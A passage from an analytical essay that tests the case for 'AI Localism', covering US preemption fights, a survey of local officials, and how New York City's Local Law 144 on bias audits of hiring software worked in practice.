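Detroit's 2025 clause, by contrast, encourages bidders to use AI, but the passage The GovLab quotes does not require them to disclose how a system works, test it or let the city audit it. The GovLab still suggests that the clause will help build a market of proposals that are "concrete, testable, and auditable". Amsterdam's terms might do that because a supplier has to meet them to get the contract, whereas a Detroit bidder can ignore the clause without losing points. The clause also appears only in formal requests for bids, so an employee who signs up for a free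 chatbot would never see it.

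## Do cities fill the gaps that national governments leave?

Much of the case for AI Localism depends on the idea that cities write rules for AI where national governments have not. That idea combines four premises:

1. National governments leave important uses of AI without adequate rules.
2. Cities have the legal power to supply those rules.
3. City officials see the effects of AI more clearly than national officials do, and residents can more easily hold them to account.
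4. Other governments learn from what a city tries.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some hiring software tested for bias. It is a useful test of the argument because researchers and state auditors have examined what happened after it took effect.

### The gap in national law

The United States had no comprehensive AI law in 2020 and still has none. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by New York City's Public Advocate, argues that states and cities are therefore developing their own approaches, and gives Local Law 144 as an example.

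But even companies that no AI law covered were subject to the federal ban on discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program was responsible. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2023 settlement with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this ban, over software that rejected all older applicants. The paper also points out that the commission typically needs a complaint to discover such a case, and applicants rarely know how a program scored them. So the gap that New York set out to fill was mostly a lack of information, since federal law already prohibited the harm but gave the public little means of detecting it.

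The European Union now has a much broader law, the AI Act, which covers the development, sale and use of AI. The European Parliament approved it in 2024, and its duties take effect over several years. It treats most hiring software as high-risk and requires public bodies to register many of the high-risk systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki had no such law when they opened their registers in 2020. A European city that opens a register today is adding to what EU law requires, for example by listing low-risk systems that the Act doesn't require it to register.

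The Act can't settle whether a particular city should use a lawful system in a particular neighborhood, and a defender of AI Localism could say so in reply. No national law could settle that, however thorough, so it is a reason to want local governance that is separate from the claim that cities fill gaps in national law.

### What cities are allowed to do

American cities get their powers from their states. A state can usually override a city's rules, and Congress can override both, which lawyers call preemption. For instance, several states restrict city-run broadband networks, so a city in one of those states could not easily copy Sandy's SandyNet.

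Since December 2025, the main threat to state AI laws has come from the federal government. The table is based on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

| Date | Federal step | Content |
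|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order | Sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Recommends a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill | Would preempt state AI laws for three years |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation |
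| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a narrower House bill | Would stop states from giving AI developers new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

By late November 2026, none of this had become a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the trade commission can override state laws without a statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

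The FRONTIER Act would probably spare most of the city measures in the GovLab's collection. It preserves rules for those who deploy or use AI, which should cover Local Law 144 and a ban on a city's own use of facial recognition. It also preserves state procurement rules, though cities would need to confirm that "state" includes them before relying on this. A law like the June draft could be much worse for cities, because a federal law that overrides state rules normally overrides local ones too.

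Federal pressure may also weaken state and local AI laws without preempting them. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements." Broadband Breakfast's reporting doesn't establish that the lawsuits caused the change. Still, a small city with two or three lawyers would have more reason than Colorado to give in to such pressure.

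Geography limits cities even where nobody overrides them. Wright and colleagues note that New York can regulate employers in the city but not software companies based elsewhere, from which most employers lease their hiring tools. Cities also cannot regulate federal agencies. In the 30 cases that *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* compares, federal agencies used AI mostly for surveillance, enforcement and regulatory oversight, while cities used it mostly for everyday services. The cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that no city can regulate some of the most consequential government uses of AI.

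### What local officials know

Berkeley illustrates the case for governing AI locally. Council members there could question a plan for police drones and postpone it. They knew the affected streets and would meet the people who lived there. But judging an AI system also takes technical knowledge, which officials don't gain just by living nearby.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local officials, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in May and June 2023, after it.

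Just over half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI (the paper gives both 52% and 54%), while 30% did. Most (57%) thought their government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Yet officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023.

The surveyed officials also did not always support the rules that AI Localism is known for. When asked which federal policies would benefit the country, 52% favored bias audits of hiring software, but more opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition than supported one. San Francisco and Portland, which have banned it, look unusual by comparison.

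These answers are more than three years old, and many officials have probably dealt with AI since. Members of Congress weren't asked the same questions, so the survey can't show that local officials know less than national ones. Higher levels of government also have trouble governing AI. New York's state comptroller found in 2025 that the state lacked an effective AI governance framework for its agencies, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

 

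Dependence on suppliers is probably a more serious problem for cities. A company risks less by refusing to answer awkward questions from a town than from a national government, and even when it answers fully, the city needs someone who can interpret the answers. A city can hire experts or borrow them from a university, but many small towns can afford neither.

### Whether cities learn from each other

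San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that public agencies could share model AI policies, contract terms and a fact sheet for suppliers to fill in. A town without the staff to write its own policy can adopt a shared one, but it still needs someone who can judge a supplier's answers.

Seattle's AI guidelines also helped shape Washington state law, according to Hatz and colleagues. The 18 American towns with surveillance laws much like Berkeley's clearly did not each write theirs from scratch, but they may have learned more from the American Civil Liberties Union, which has circulated a model bill, than from each other. New York's council has approved a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices, making it the second city to do so, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. New York may have copied the first city, but being second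 doesn't prove that it did.

Cities can also copy a rule without learning whether it works. If they join another government's AI contract without adding their own terms, they copy its omissions too. Officials need to know how an experiment turned out to learn from it, but they can rarely find that in the GovLab's repository. Local Law 144 is unusual among local measures because outsiders have studied its results closely.

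### Local Law 144 in practice

The city council passed the law on 10 November 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned that December, according to the certificate attached to New York City's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). After two delays, it took effect in July 2023. It gives employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion three main duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year.
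- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the results on its website.
- **Notice.** The employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the "impact ratio", the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

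Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law. The city was relying on publicity to make employers want fairer tools, since applicants could avoid employers with bad results.

For that to work, employers have to publish. About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites as if looking for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

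These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law.

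Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published audit could provide evidence for a much more expensive discrimination case. This may help explain why nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, since employers with worse results could avoid posting them.

Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection that they know of, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers consider the audits inadequate tests of bias. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and a tool that seemed to pass could often have failed if those applicants had been counted.

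The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025, auditors from the state comptroller's office called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

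The misrouted calls are especially damaging to the case for proximity, because enforcement depended on complaints and a resident who called the hotline to make one would usually have failed. But the city already had the expertise and the hotline, so it could fix much of this without a new law. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and staff training.

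The law remains in force, and the department now has more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement. Law firms such as WilmerHale and DLA Piper have an interest in such warnings because they sell compliance advice. A tougher department could also focus on other laws. Even if it enforced this one perfectly, employers would still decide how much weight to give a tool, and so whether the law applies to them.

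### Quicker, more direct and more impactful?

Marcucci and colleagues claim that cities and states govern AI at a "quicker, more direct, and more impactful level" than national governments. The evidence differs a good deal between these three claims.

Cities have often been quicker to pass AI laws. New York's council took up its hiring bill in 2020 and passed it in under two years, while the EU needed about three years for the AI Act and Congress has passed nothing comparable. But the AI Act covers far more, and New York took another 20 months to put its law into effect.

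"More direct" fairly describes a city's control over its own departments, as with San Francisco's facial recognition ban, but it fits New York's Local Law 144 poorly. There, the city regulates an employer, who leases a tool from a supplier and hires an auditor. An applicant must then find and understand the auditor's report.

No good evidence supports the claim that local AI governance is "more impactful". Local Law 144 is one of the most closely studied local AI laws in the country, yet Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether it has reduced or increased discrimination.

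In the 2022 report, Marcucci and colleagues also take the more modest position that local governance suits specific, small-scale problems, and that cities still need national policy to complement their efforts and give them a common direction. The hiring law supports this view. A national law could bind software suppliers wherever they are and set a minimum standard of fairness, while a city could inform applicants and take their complaints.

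### Local governance and AI globalism

Verhulst extended this argument to global governance in 2023. He uses "AI globalism" for attempts to govern AI through international summits, principles and institutions, including proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He accepts that a technology that crosses borders needs international coordination, but wants cities and states to develop their own rules alongside it. He calls the two approaches "necessarily complementary". Rules made at different levels can still conflict, and the American fight over preemption is about which should prevail.

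By January 2025 the emphasis had moved further toward the local level. Verhulst and Chwalisz (the PDF misprints the year as 2024) argue against spending heavily on a global citizens' assembly on AI. A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people who reflect the wider population, gives them time to hear from experts, and asks them to agree on recommendations. Verhulst and Chwalisz object that no global authority could enforce a global assembly's decisions. They point to a global assembly on climate change, which produced seven broad, one-sentence statements and, as far as they can tell, had little concrete effect.

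They claim four benefits for local engagement instead:

- **Contextual expertise.** Residents know how AI affects local services and which values are at stake.
- **Trust.** People trust decisions more when they can watch and influence them.
- **Social license.** Continued engagement can win a community's informal consent to an AI system.
- **Legitimate, informed decisions.** An assembly gives ordinary people time to weigh trade-offs and find common ground.

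All four are plausible, but Verhulst and Chwalisz support them mostly with reasoning. They criticize the climate assembly for lacking tangible results, but they don't name a local assembly that changed how a government used AI. Their example of contextual expertise is that people in different countries may have different values about AI in healthcare, which supports national assemblies at least as much as city ones.

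Their point about enforcement is stronger, and it applies to cities as well. An assembly of New Yorkers could recommend that hiring software meet a minimum standard of fairness, and the city could require this of local employers but not of distant suppliers. Verhulst and Chwalisz seem to allow for this, because they also propose EU-wide assemblies to advise on the EU's AI laws. These assemblies would not be local, but the EU can act on their advice.
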